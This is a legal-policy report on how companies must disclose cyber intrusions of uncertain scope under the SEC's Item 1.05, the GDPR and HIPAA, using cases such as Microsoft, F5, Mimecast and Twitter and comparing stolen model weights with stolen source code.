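On 12 January 2024 Microsoft discovered that Russian state hackers, whom it calls Midnight Blizzard, had been reading some of its employees' email since late November. They had tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked on an old test account, then used that account's permissions to reach the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft filed under Item 1.05 on 19 January, four business days after the discovery, and amended the report on 8 March. The table compares Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) and its attached blog post with the amendment (Microsoft (2024)).

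| Subject | 19 January | 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Intruders took information from "a very small percentage" of employee accounts | Same account |
| Source code | No evidence so far of any access (in the blog post) | Intruders had gained, or tried to gain, access to some repositories |
| AI systems | No evidence so far of any access (in the blog post) | Not mentioned |
| State of the attack | Microsoft had removed the intruders from the email accounts | Attack still going on, with more unauthorised access possible |
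| Operations | No material impact so far | No material impact so far |
| Finances | Not yet determined "whether" a material impact was reasonably likely | Not yet determined "that" a material impact was reasonably likely |

Microsoft's first report may have been accurate at the time. According to the amendment, the intruders used information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, so they may have reached the source code only after 19 January. Microsoft did not say when the intruders reached the code or when it learned that they had. An investor who concluded from the January blog post that the source code was safe was relying on one week of investigation.

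Microsoft put its most reassuring sentence, about source code and AI systems, in a blog post that it furnished under a different item of Form 8-K. Companies face less legal liability for material furnished this way than for the text of an Item 1.05 report, although the SEC's antifraud rule covers both.

In January Microsoft had left open whether a material financial impact was likely. In March it changed "whether" to "that", saying only that it had not concluded that such an impact was likely. This would be true if Microsoft was still deciding or if it had decided that the impact would be small. Investors could not tell from either version how likely Microsoft thought serious damage was.

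Microsoft also never reported under Item 1.05 how the matter ended. It was still trying to evict the hackers on the day of the amendment, Fortune (2024) reported, and Edgar.tools lists no further Item 1.05 filing from the company in the following two years. In the amendment, Microsoft described only access and attempted access to source code, and did not say whether the intruders copied any.

### F5, August to October 2025

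F5 makes equipment and software that direct and protect traffic to websites and applications. Many large companies and government agencies use its main product line, BIG-IP. On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that hackers working for a foreign state were in its systems. On 12 September, the US Department of Justice determined that delaying disclosure was warranted. F5 filed under Item 1.05 on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery.

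F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) does not give the date on which the company judged the incident material. The other dates are consistent with a single 30-day Justice Department delay from a deadline of about 15 September. If so, F5 made its judgement around 9 September, a month after the discovery. That month would account for almost half of the 67 days, and the delay for most of the rest.

By the time it filed, F5 could describe the theft in some detail. The intruders had long-term access to the systems on which F5 develops BIG-IP and to an internal library of engineering knowledge. They took parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about security flaws that F5 was working on but had not yet announced. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

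F5 wrote that it did not know of any critical flaws among the unannounced ones, or of anyone exploiting them. It had found no evidence that the intruders had altered its source code or its process for building and releasing software, and outside security firms had reviewed that conclusion. It also listed systems where it had found no evidence of access, such as those holding its financial and customer-relations data. Like Microsoft, F5 reported no material impact on operations and was still evaluating the financial impact.

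The strength of these negative findings depends on how far back F5's records went. A senator's letter to F5, published by the Senate HELP Committee, refers to access possibly as early as 2023. If F5 kept the relevant logs for only 90 days, as victims of the BRICKSTORM intrusions typically did, it had little direct evidence of what happened earlier. The outside review makes F5's conclusions more credible, but the reviewers could not examine any logs that had expired.

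On the day F5 filed, US and British cybersecurity agencies issued alerts, and a senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises (Bloomberg Government, *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach*, 2025). People familiar with the matter blamed Chinese state hackers (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5*, 2025). F5's shares fell 13.2% over the next five trading days.

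The delay both hurt and helped F5's customers. For two months they ran equipment without knowing that a hostile state had information about its unrepaired flaws. An earlier announcement would have let them watch their networks more closely, but other attackers would also have learned where to look before F5 finished its repairs. The loss was more straightforward for investors who bought F5 shares in September, because the price they paid did not reflect the theft.

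### How far source code resembles model weights

Source code is the closest precedent for model weights in these filings. Both are files that a company keeps secret because its business depends on them, and a thief can copy either without disturbing the original. Neither need contain personal data. In both cases, the harm is that the company loses an advantage over competitors or a hostile state gains a capability, perhaps long after the theft. This helps explain why Microsoft and F5 could report no material impact on operations. An AI company whose weights had been stolen could probably truthfully report the same.

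Stolen model weights differ from stolen source code in what the thief can do with them. Someone who steals part of a program's source code can study it for flaws, but needs the rest of the code, and often the people who understand it, to offer a competing product. The developer can fix the flaws in a new version, so the stolen code gradually loses value. A complete set of weights is close to a finished product for anyone with the computing power and the architecture. The developer cannot fix the thief's copy, and a newer model makes that copy less valuable only by comparison.

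Partial theft is also usually less serious for model weights than for source code. F5 lost "certain portions" of its code, and even a small portion can reveal an exploitable flaw. A small portion of a model's weights is usually of little use because the model needs nearly all of them to work properly. An AI company can be fairly calm if it knows that an intruder copied 5% of the files, but not if it knows only that the intruder copied *at least* 5%, because the intruder may have nearly all of them.

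The reassurances in the two filings would also be less useful after a theft of model weights. F5's finding that nobody had altered its code was important because altered code could have given the intruders a way into its customers' networks. Tampering with weights would be dangerous too, but a thief who wants to run the model has no reason to alter the original. A company that announced only that its weights were unmodified would not be telling investors whether someone had copied them.

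### The October 2024 settlements

The SEC has punished companies for describing intrusions misleadingly. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds, and used it to enter the systems of many SolarWinds customers. On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that these hackers had compromised. The companies had made their statements before Item 1.05 existed, so the cases concerned the general duty not to mislead investors. According to the SEC's orders, each company knew more about its intrusion than it told investors.

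| Company | What it knew | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys (IT services) | Hackers had entered its systems twice and taken gigabytes of data | Cyber incidents were a hypothetical risk | $4 million |
| Avaya (business communications) | Hackers had read emails and reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | Hackers had accessed a limited number of emails | $1 million |
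| Check Point (network security) | Hackers had entered its systems | Intrusions were a risk, described in general terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast (email security) | Hackers had taken much of the source code for some functions and reached many customers' encrypted credentials | Hackers had taken some source code, with no account of its nature, and no figure for the credentials | $990,000 |

RiskTemplate's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* (2026) also lists the Check Point and Mimecast penalties, and Vaquill puts the four companies' total penalties at about $7 million. The companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

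Mimecast's case is the most relevant to model weights. The company told investors in 2021 that the stolen code was incomplete and could not run any part of its service. The SEC later objected that the hackers had taken between 50% and 76% of the code for three functions, including the one customers used to connect Mimecast to Microsoft's email service. Both descriptions could be true. An AI company that lost half of a model's files would also have to choose between describing what the thief lacked and how much the thief had taken.

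Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda, who had also opposed Item 1.05, dissented. They accused the SEC of judging the companies in hindsight and of treating details as material that investors would not have cared about, such as the exact share of Mimecast's code that was stolen. They expected companies to protect themselves by filling their reports with trivial incidents. According to Debevoise, they also questioned how useful Item 1.05 disclosures were.

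Their objection is more convincing for Avaya and Mimecast than for Unisys. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed the intrusions, so the dispute was about how much detail investors needed. Unisys described intrusions as a mere possibility when it had already had two, and readers could not have guessed this from its reports.

In all four cases the SEC faulted the companies for leaving out what they knew, not for failing to find out more. A company that truthfully reports that it cannot determine whether an intruder copied its files is therefore in a better position than one that reports a minor incident while its investigators suspect a major one. The harder case is a company that has confirmed an intrusion but only suspects theft, and continues to warn investors in its regular reports that someone "could" steal its technology. That warning is still literally true, but it comes close to what Unisys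 did.

### The end of the SolarWinds case

The SEC had also sued SolarWinds itself and its head of security, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023. It argued that the company had misled investors about the quality of its security before the attack and about the attack afterwards. On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls, because those rules exist to keep financial information accurate.

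Judge Engelmayer also dismissed the claims about the Form 8-K that SolarWinds filed on 14 December 2020, two days after it learned that hackers had compromised Orion. The SEC complained that the filing left out earlier incidents at two customers. The judge found that the SEC was relying on hindsight, and that the filing had conveyed how serious the attack was while the company was still investigating. This is one of the few court decisions on a filing made within days of discovering a breach, and it favours companies that report early and incompletely, provided they do not play down what they already know.

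The remaining claims concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website about its security practices. The SEC dropped them on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reports that many lawyers and security executives had called the case an overreach. Vaquill concludes that the SEC will now pursue clearly false statements to investors rather than disputes about a company's internal controls.

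If that is right, a company that is unsure what an intruder took has less reason to fear SEC action over a careful but incomplete filing. The same is true if it investigates slowly and files nothing, because a case about delay would probably depend on the company's internal procedures. According to Debevoise, the SEC had brought no case under Item 1.05 by February 2025, so courts had yet to test the meaning of "without unreasonable delay".

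### A gang reports its victim

In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, claimed to have stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for banks and credit unions. When MeridianLink did not pay, the gang filed a complaint with the SEC accusing the company of failing to report the breach under Item 1.05 within four business days. The gang then published screenshots of the complaint on its website.

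The complaint was wrong about the law, because companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 for another month. Even if the rule had already applied, the gang could not have known whether or when MeridianLink had judged the incident material. MeridianLink said it had contained the incident and found no evidence that anyone had entered the systems that serve its customers.

A gang can file such a complaint with almost no effort, and it can cause trouble even if it is wrong. A company facing one has to consider how its silence will look if the SEC asks questions. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to tell the SEC early about incidents that are likely to be material, because they are less likely to get credit for cooperating if the agency first hears of the breach from someone else (*Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*). The firm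 also warns that reporting an incident that proves immaterial can bring expense and unwanted scrutiny.

The threat is strongest when the company doesn't know the scope, because the thief does. Suppose a company with few logs concludes that an incident is immaterial because it finds no sign that anyone took its data. A gang that has the data can contradict the company by publishing a sample, but even a gang that has none can claim to have it, and the company will struggle to disprove the claim. According to SEC staff guidance from June 2024, summarised by Vaquill, paying a ransom does not remove the company's duty to judge whether the incident was material, and the size of the payment may itself bear on that judgment.

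## The GDPR: 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach

The 72-hour clock in the EU's GDPR starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, even if it has not yet judged how serious the breach is. Under the SEC rule, by contrast, a company can spend weeks judging whether an incident is material before its four business days begin. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to organisations in the EU that handle personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, and to foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

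### What counts as a breach, and who reports it

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Accidents count as well as attacks. Because unauthorised access is enough, an organisation may have to report a breach even if it has no evidence that an intruder copied the data.

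The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities and publishes guidance on how they read the law. According to its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a hospital that temporarily cannot open its patients' records has also had a breach, because the loss of access could endanger lives. An incident that affects no personal data falls outside the GDPR's breach rules, however serious it is. A theft of model weights is therefore covered only if the weights, or something taken with them, contain personal data.

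The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for reporting a breach. A *processor*, such as a cloud provider that stores the data for the controller, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay and does not have to assess the risk first. The EDPB considers the controller aware, in principle, once the processor has told it.

The controller then reports to a national data protection authority. A company that operates in several EU countries normally reports to the authority where it has its main establishment. A company with no establishment in the EU must report to the authority of every member state where affected people live. An American company in this position, with customers throughout the EU, could have to file 27 reports within the same 72 hours.

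### The reporting thresholds

Article 33 requires the controller to notify the authority unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Possible harms include identity theft, fraud, discrimination and reputational damage. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. The EDPB says this higher threshold spares people a stream of unnecessary warnings. The controller must record every breach, even those it doesn't report, so that the authority can check its decisions.

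If an organisation loses a laptop that is securely encrypted, the key is safe and another copy of the data exists, the breach is unlikely to harm anyone, so the organisation must record the breach but need not report it. If the organisation later learns that someone else has the key, it must reassess the risk and may have to report the breach.

Under these thresholds, notifying the authority is the safer choice when facts are missing. Suppose a company knows that an intruder opened its customer database but not which records the intruder read. It can hardly claim that harm is unlikely, so it has to notify the authority. It has to tell its customers only if a high risk is likely, and it may not know whether that is the case. If the authority thinks a high risk is likely, it can order the company to tell them.

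A controller that fails to notify the authority or the people affected faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can also fine it separately for the poor security that led to the breach.

### The test for awareness

Doubt about whether a breach happened at all, however, delays the start of the clock. The EDPB considers a controller aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After an alert from its own systems, a customer or a journalist, the controller may carry out "a short period of investigation", during which it does not count as aware. It should begin this investigation as soon as possible and may take longer only in exceptional cases. Once aware, it assesses the risk to people during the 72 hours and can investigate the full scope afterwards.

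The EDPB does not specify how many days the investigation may take or how probable a breach must be to meet the required certainty. One respondent to its consultation on the guidelines called "aware" a bit vague and asked whether "short" meant a day, a week or a month. The EDPB had asked only for comments on how the rules apply to companies outside the EU, and it left the rest of the text unchanged apart from editorial corrections.

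Its examples are mostly easy cases. A controller is aware of a breach once an outsider sends it customer data that the outsider should not have, or once it checks its systems after a ransom demand and confirms the attack. The most interesting example is a lost USB stick containing unencrypted data. The controller may never learn whether anyone read the data, but losing the stick is itself a breach, so the 72 hours start when the controller realises the stick is missing.

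This reasoning rarely helps with a network intrusion. An intruder who copies files leaves the originals in place, so the controller hasn't lost any data. Whether the controller is aware of a breach then depends on its evidence that someone accessed the data.

### From an alert to a corrected report

Suppose a European retailer's monitoring tool raises an alert at 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026 because an employee's account was unusually active overnight.

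| Time | Hours since the alert | Hours since awareness | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 09:00 | 0 | Not yet aware | The retailer starts a short investigation |
| Tuesday 3 November, 15:00 | 30 | 0 | Investigators find that an outsider used the account to open the customer database |
| Friday 6 November, 10:00 | 97 | 67 | The retailer files an interim notice |
| Friday 6 November, 15:00 | 102 | 72 | The deadline passes |
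| Friday 20 November, 09:00 | 432 | 402 | The retailer corrects its notice |

A notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the controller's response, and name a contact. Where possible, it must also give the approximate number of people and records involved. On 6 November the retailer knows that the database covers 400,000 customers, but not how many records the outsider opened or whether the outsider copied anything. It says this in its notice and gives 400,000 as the upper limit. Two weeks later its investigators recover logs showing that the outsider opened the records of 12,000 customers, and the retailer sends the authority the new figure.

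Article 33(4) lets the controller report in phases, provided that it supplies the missing information without undue further delay. The EDPB calls phased reporting "a safe way" to comply when a breach is certain but its extent is unknown. It advises the controller to say in the first notice that more details will follow, and expects the authority to agree with the controller on how and when to provide them.

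The first notice can report a breach that never happened. If the investigators discover on 20 November that the "outsider" was the employee, doing authorised work from a hotel, the retailer tells the authority and records the incident as not being a breach. The EDPB states that there is no penalty for such a false alarm.

A controller that misses the 72 hours must explain the delay when it reports. The EDPB accepts that notices will occasionally be late, for example when a controller discovers several similar breaches in quick succession and combines them in one notice.

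### How long an organisation can stay unsure

Now suppose that the retailer's database keeps no record of who opens it. On Tuesday afternoon the investigators know that an outsider used an account with access to the database. They don't know whether the outsider opened it, but they put the chance at 30%. That is hardly "a reasonable degree of certainty", so on this reading the 72 hours have not begun and never will unless better evidence appears.

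The threshold formula suggests that the retailer should often report anyway. The authority does not punish false alarms or normally publish the notices it receives, so a mistaken report does little harm (*C* is low). With the earlier figures for a confidential report, a probability of about 9% was enough to justify reporting. The GDPR allows the retailer to report at 30% but does not require it to, whereas HIPAA, the US health privacy law, presumes a breach until the organisation shows otherwise.

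A controller cannot delay notification indefinitely because it is unsure whether a breach occurred. It has to act on any initial alert. If it is slow and a breach did occur, the authority can treat the delay as a failure to notify, according to the EDPB. The controller also needs technical measures to establish quickly whether a breach has happened, so a company that cannot tell because it kept no logs may have broken the GDPR's security rules, even if it has not broken the reporting rule.

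These limits concern the quality of the company's investigation and security. They don't oblige a company to report a doubt that remains after a prompt and competent investigation. The duty to keep records also applies only to breaches, so the retailer need not list a suspicion in its register. Keeping no record at all would still be unwise, because if the data appeared online a year later, the retailer would have to show that it had investigated properly.

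### Fines for late and incomplete reports

The best-known decision on when a controller becomes aware of a breach concerns Twitter. A flaw in its Android app made some users' protected tweets public when they changed the email address on their account. A researcher reported the flaw through Twitter's bug bounty programme on 26 December 2018. By 3 January 2019, staff at Twitter's American parent company, the processor, had recognised a possible data breach. Because of a mistake in the internal procedure, the Irish subsidiary, the controller, heard of it only on 7 January. The subsidiary notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission the next day and argued that it had met the deadline.

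The Commission disagreed and announced a €450,000 fine on 15 December 2020. It held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, because a processor's failure to pass on the news does not excuse the controller. The report was therefore due on 6 January, two days before it arrived. The fine also covered Twitter's records of the breach, which lacked the detail the Commission needed to check the timing. The Commission had first proposed a fine of between €135,000 and €275,000, but other national authorities objected and the EDPB instructed it to raise the amount. The final fine was less than 1% of the maximum, which was about $60 million based on Twitter's revenue of roughly $3 billion.

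Awareness therefore includes what a controller would have known if its procedures had worked. This stops a company from delaying the deadline by keeping news of a breach from the people responsible for reporting it. In Twitter's case somebody already had the evidence, so the Commission didn't have to decide when a company becomes aware if nobody can establish what happened. Twitter was unsure only about the scope. The flaw dated from November 2014, but Twitter could trace affected users back only to September 2017, and identified 88,726 of them in Europe.

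Booking.com took longer to report a breach. Criminals telephoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and tricked them into revealing their passwords for Booking.com's systems. The criminals obtained the data of 4,109 guests, including the credit card details of 283. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that Booking.com knew of the breach on 13 January 2019. The company told the affected customers on 4 February and the authority on 7 February, 22 days after the deadline for reporting it. On 31 March 2021, the authority announced a fine of €475,000.

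Twitter reported its breach two days late and Booking.com 22 days late, yet their fines were almost the same. Two decisions by different authorities are too few to show how either sets its fines, but a company could not assume from them that a short delay would bring a small fine.

A controller can be fined more for an incomplete report than for a late one. On 17 December 2024 the Irish Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts. Most of the fine was for how Meta had designed its systems, but €8 million was for leaving out of its breach notice information that it could and should have included, and €3 million was for failing to document the breach properly. An interim notice protects a controller only when the missing facts are ones it doesn't yet have. The SEC made a similar distinction when it penalised Unisys and the other companies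 in 2024.

### Whether organisations report too much

The law firm DLA Piper reported in its annual survey of January 2026 that breach notifications across Europe averaged 443 a day, or about 160,000 a year, up 22% from 363 a day a year earlier. The survey does not establish how many of these notifications concerned trivial breaches or false alarms, so the rise could reflect more attacks, better detection or more cautious lawyers.

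Critics of the current rule say that it encourages organisations to report almost everything. A controller faces no penalty for reporting a harmless breach, but can be fined heavily if it misjudges the risk and fails to report a serious one. Authorities then spend time sorting through minor reports that they could spend on serious ones. However, a notice can also lead the authority to examine the controller's security, which may deter some controllers from reporting.

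Reports of minor breaches can also be useful. Several small breaches at different companies may reveal a weakness in a shared supplier that no single company would notice. In the EDPB's view, one benefit of early notice is that the authority can help the controller decide correctly whether to inform the people affected. If a controller reports only the breaches it already considers dangerous, the authority cannot correct it when it underestimates one.

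### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The table draws on the summary of that position in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) and takes further details from a draft of 22 June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

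| Part of the rule | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Awareness | No change | No change |
| Clock | 72 hours | 96 hours | Accepts 96 hours |
| Threshold for notifying the authority | Every breach, unless a risk is unlikely | Only breaches likely to cause a high risk | Accepts the higher threshold |
| Where to report | National data protection authority | Through one entry point for the whole EU | Through one entry point in each member state |
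| Common form and list of high-risk cases | None in the GDPR | EDPB drafts them and the Commission adopts them | EDPB decides on both and publishes them (June draft) |
| Record of every breach | Required | Required | Required |

The extra 24 hours would make little difference to a controller that does not know whether a breach has happened, because the clock would still start with awareness. The retailer's deadline would move from Friday afternoon to Saturday afternoon, but the 30 hours of investigation before the clock started would stay the same. Twitter would still have reported about a day late.

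The higher threshold matters more. At present, a company that knows an intruder opened its customer database, but not which records, has to notify the authority because it cannot say the risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, it would have to notify only if a high risk were likely. A company with poor logs could argue that it has no evidence of a high risk and notify nobody. In effect, the amendment would shift the burden of proof, so that a lack of evidence would become a reason not to report.

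The Council's June draft contains some safeguards against this. A controller would still have to assess the risk of each breach and keep complete records. The EDPB would publish a list of circumstances in which a high risk is likely, and the Council's draft adds a second list of circumstances in which a high risk is not likely. If the first list covered intrusions of unknown scope into sensitive databases, it would close much of the gap. The records are a weaker safeguard, because an authority that has not heard of a breach has little reason to ask for them.

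In a joint opinion of 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed both the higher threshold for breach reporting and the longer deadline. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that they expected the changes to reduce paperwork without weakening data protection. The authorities' view deserves weight because they know what the notices contain, though they would also benefit from a lighter workload.

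They strongly opposed another part of the package, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's wording, information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the people concerned. This could have exempted some thefts from the breach rules, because an organisation has no personal data breach if the stolen information is not personal data in its hands. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition.

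The entry points are meant to spare companies from reporting the same incident separately under several EU laws. Each would also accept reports under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, according to Cornelißen. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council wants an EU-level information point and more uniform rules for cross-border incidents. Under the June draft, controllers would keep notifying their data protection authority directly until the national entry points exist.

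Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections that Rudl describes concern website cookies, and Cornelißen reports that Germany also wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. Neither account mentions opposition to the new breach rules, so these seem to have been among the less disputed parts of the package.

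The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the package's privacy provisions. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it cannot start negotiating with the Council until then. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of that year, and the data protection part will miss that date.

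Even after a deal, the Parliament and the Council must formally adopt the text and set the date from which it applies. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) points out that the Council's vote has not changed any existing duty. In December 2026, a controller must still notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of any breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.

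## HIPAA: a breach is presumed unless the organisation shows otherwise

The retailer with a 30% suspicion could stay silent under the GDPR, but an American hospital with similar doubts about its patients' records must presume a breach unless it can show otherwise. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, governs how the US health sector handles information about identifiable patients. The HITECH Act of 2009 added the duty to report breaches, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces the detailed rule. The rule applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of these ("business associates").

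### What the rule presumes

*§ 164.402 Definitions*, in title 45 of the eCFR (the federal government's online edition of its regulations), defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information that HIPAA's privacy rule does not permit and that "compromises the security or privacy" of the information. The rule presumes that any event of this kind that the privacy rule does not permit is a breach, unless the organisation demonstrates "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised" through a risk assessment that considers at least four factors.

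A separate section in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* puts the burden of proof on the organisation. If HHS asks why it did not notify, the organisation has to produce its risk assessment or show that an exception applied. HHS's *Breach Notification* adds that an organisation may notify without doing the assessment.

The presumption applies only if someone has obtained, seen or used health information without permission, which an odd network alert does not establish. But HHS interprets this condition broadly, and expects a risk assessment after a laptop is stolen, for example, even though the thief may never have switched it on. HHS has not put a number on "low probability", so organisations have to judge for themselves whether 5% or 15% is low enough.

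### Why HHS dropped the test of significant harm

The first version of the rule, from 2009, was more lenient. Under its wording, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2010), an incident compromised health information only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. HHS chose this test to match many state laws and to avoid sending people too many notices about trivial events.

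HHS published the current test on 25 January 2013 in *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013). In the preamble, HHS recognised that some organisations might have read the earlier harm test as setting "a much higher threshold" for notification than it had intended. HHS had meant notice to be the normal outcome, and wrote the presumption into the definition of a breach to make this clear. It did not estimate how many organisations had misread the test or how many breaches they had not reported.

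HHS also found the harm test too subjective, because two organisations could judge the same loss differently. Under the new test, organisations assess what happened to the information and speculate much less about what might happen to the patient.

About 60 comments supported keeping the old test, from care providers, insurers, professional associations and some members of Congress. About ten opposed it, mainly from consumer groups and other members of Congress. HHS largely sided with the opponents, but rejected the strictest proposal, to require notice after every violation. It gave the example of a fax sent to the wrong doctor, who calls to say that he has destroyed it. HHS thought that telling the patient would cause needless worry, and that people who received many such notices would stop paying attention.

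In *HHS Makes Significant Changes to HIPAA Breach Notification Rules*, Altholz (2013) wrote that the presumption "effectively turns the prior rule on its head". The difference is greatest when evidence is missing. Under the 2009 wording, a hospital that could not tell whether an intruder had read its records could argue that nothing pointed to a significant risk of harm. Since 2013, the same lack of evidence has made it harder to show a low probability of compromise. The EU's Digital Omnibus would move European law in roughly the opposite direction.

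### The four factors

The first factor is the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients. Credit card and social security numbers, which criminals can use for fraud, count against the organisation, as do detailed medical histories. A list of names, addresses and hospital numbers identifies people. A list of discharge dates and diagnoses might too, depending on how rare the diagnoses are and how small the town is. Altholz sees a trace of the old harm test here, since an organisation may still argue that the information, such as a prescription for a high dose of vitamin D, was harmless.

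The second factor is who used or received the information. The risk is lower if the recipient is another hospital or a federal agency, because both are also legally required to protect it. The risk is higher if the recipient can work out whom the information describes. For example, an employer who receives treatment dates without names could match them to days when staff were absent.

The third factor, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information, is the hardest to assess when the scope is unknown. If an organisation recovers a stolen laptop and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, it can conclude that the thief could have accessed the information but did not. By contrast, a stranger who opens a misaddressed letter and calls to report the mistake has already seen the information. HHS refused to exempt recovered laptops automatically, so an organisation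 that recovers one still has to write up its assessment. It also may not delay notice in the hope that a missing computer will turn up.

The fourth factor is how far the organisation has reduced the risk since the incident, for example by getting the recipient to promise to destroy the information. A hospital may be able to rely on such a promise from its own employee or another hospital, but HHS warns that a promise from some other recipients may not be enough.

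The organisation has to address all four factors and weigh them together. HHS expects a thorough, good-faith assessment with reasonable conclusions.

### Exceptions and encrypted data

The rule has three exceptions, all for minor mishaps. The first covers an employee who opens a record by mistake, in good faith and in the course of the job, as long as nobody misuses the information afterwards. The second covers an accidental disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorised to handle health information. The third applies when the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information, as when a misaddressed letter comes back unopened. None helps much when an intruder is in the organisation's systems.

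The duty to notify covers only "unsecured" health information. HHS accepts two ways of securing it, encryption and destruction, both to federal technical standards. If a thief takes properly encrypted files without the key, the organisation does not need to assess the risk or notify anyone.

This exemption works better for lost devices than for intrusions. Many full-disk encryption products protect a laptop only while it is switched off. Once a user signs in, the computer decrypts each file as the user opens it, and malware running under that user's account can read the same files. HHS's ransomware guidance, *FACT SHEET*, treats those files as unsecured and presumes a breach. An intruder who takes over an account on a running server may also see everything in readable form.

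### Sixty days from discovery

The organisation must notify the affected patients "without unreasonable delay" and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach. Sixty days is the outer limit, so an organisation that has its facts after two weeks should not wait for the last day. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the organisation must notify HHS at the same time, and HHS publishes the report. It must also tell the news media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected. It can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year.

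The 60-day limit runs from when the organisation first knows of the incident, even if it is not yet clear whether the incident was a breach. Some commenters wanted it to start only after an investigation had confirmed a breach, and some wanted 120 days. HHS refused both requests because longer delays could leave patients less able to protect themselves. HIPAA still allows far more time than the SEC rule or the GDPR.

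The law also treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". The knowledge of any employee or agent counts, except that of the person responsible for the breach. Commenters asked HHS to count only what managers knew, but the statute refers to any employee. To judge diligence, HHS considers whether the organisation took reasonable steps to learn of breaches and whether it ignored signs that a careful organisation would have investigated.

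The notice can be incomplete. The organisation must describe what happened and which types of information were involved "to the extent possible", and can send further letters as it learns more. The organisation must delay notice if a law enforcement official states that notifying people would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. The delay lasts for the period specified if the statement is written, and for at most 30 days if it is oral.

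### A records server with three days of missing logs

Suppose that on Monday 2 November 2026 a hospital technician finds an unfamiliar administrator account on a server that holds the records of 80,000 patients. An intruder created the account on 20 October. The server's logs show the intruder signing in several times and looking through lists of files without opening any, but the logs for 24 to 26 October are missing.

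| Factor | If the logs were complete | With three days missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Names, diagnoses and social security numbers, which count against the hospital | The same |
| Person | An unknown intruder with no duty to protect the information | The same |
| Acquired or viewed | The logs show that the intruder opened no records | The hospital cannot say what the intruder did on those days |
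| Mitigation | The hospital has closed the account, and the intruder has no copies to recover | The hospital has closed the account but cannot recover any copies |
| Likely result | The hospital can probably show a low probability of compromise | The hospital probably has to notify all 80,000 patients |

The hospital has no evidence of theft in either case. The third factor outweighs the first two when the logs are complete, but the gap in the logs leaves the hospital with nothing to offset those two and little basis for omitting any patient from the list.

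A hypothetical example shows how much three days of missing logs can matter. Suppose the hospital first estimates a 30% chance of theft, complete logs would certainly reveal a theft, and a thief was equally likely to act on any of the 14 days. Clean logs for the other 11 days reduce the chance of theft to about 8%, which the hospital might call low. But if the intruder deleted the logs, any theft most likely happened on the missing days. If there was an 80% chance that a thief would have acted on those days, the chance of theft is still about 26%.

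Other records may provide some of the missing evidence. If the firewall shows that the server sent only 2 megabytes to outside addresses during those three days, the intruder cannot have copied all of a 200-gigabyte database. But 2 megabytes of text can hold the names and diagnoses of thousands of patients, so the firewall record would not rule out a smaller theft.

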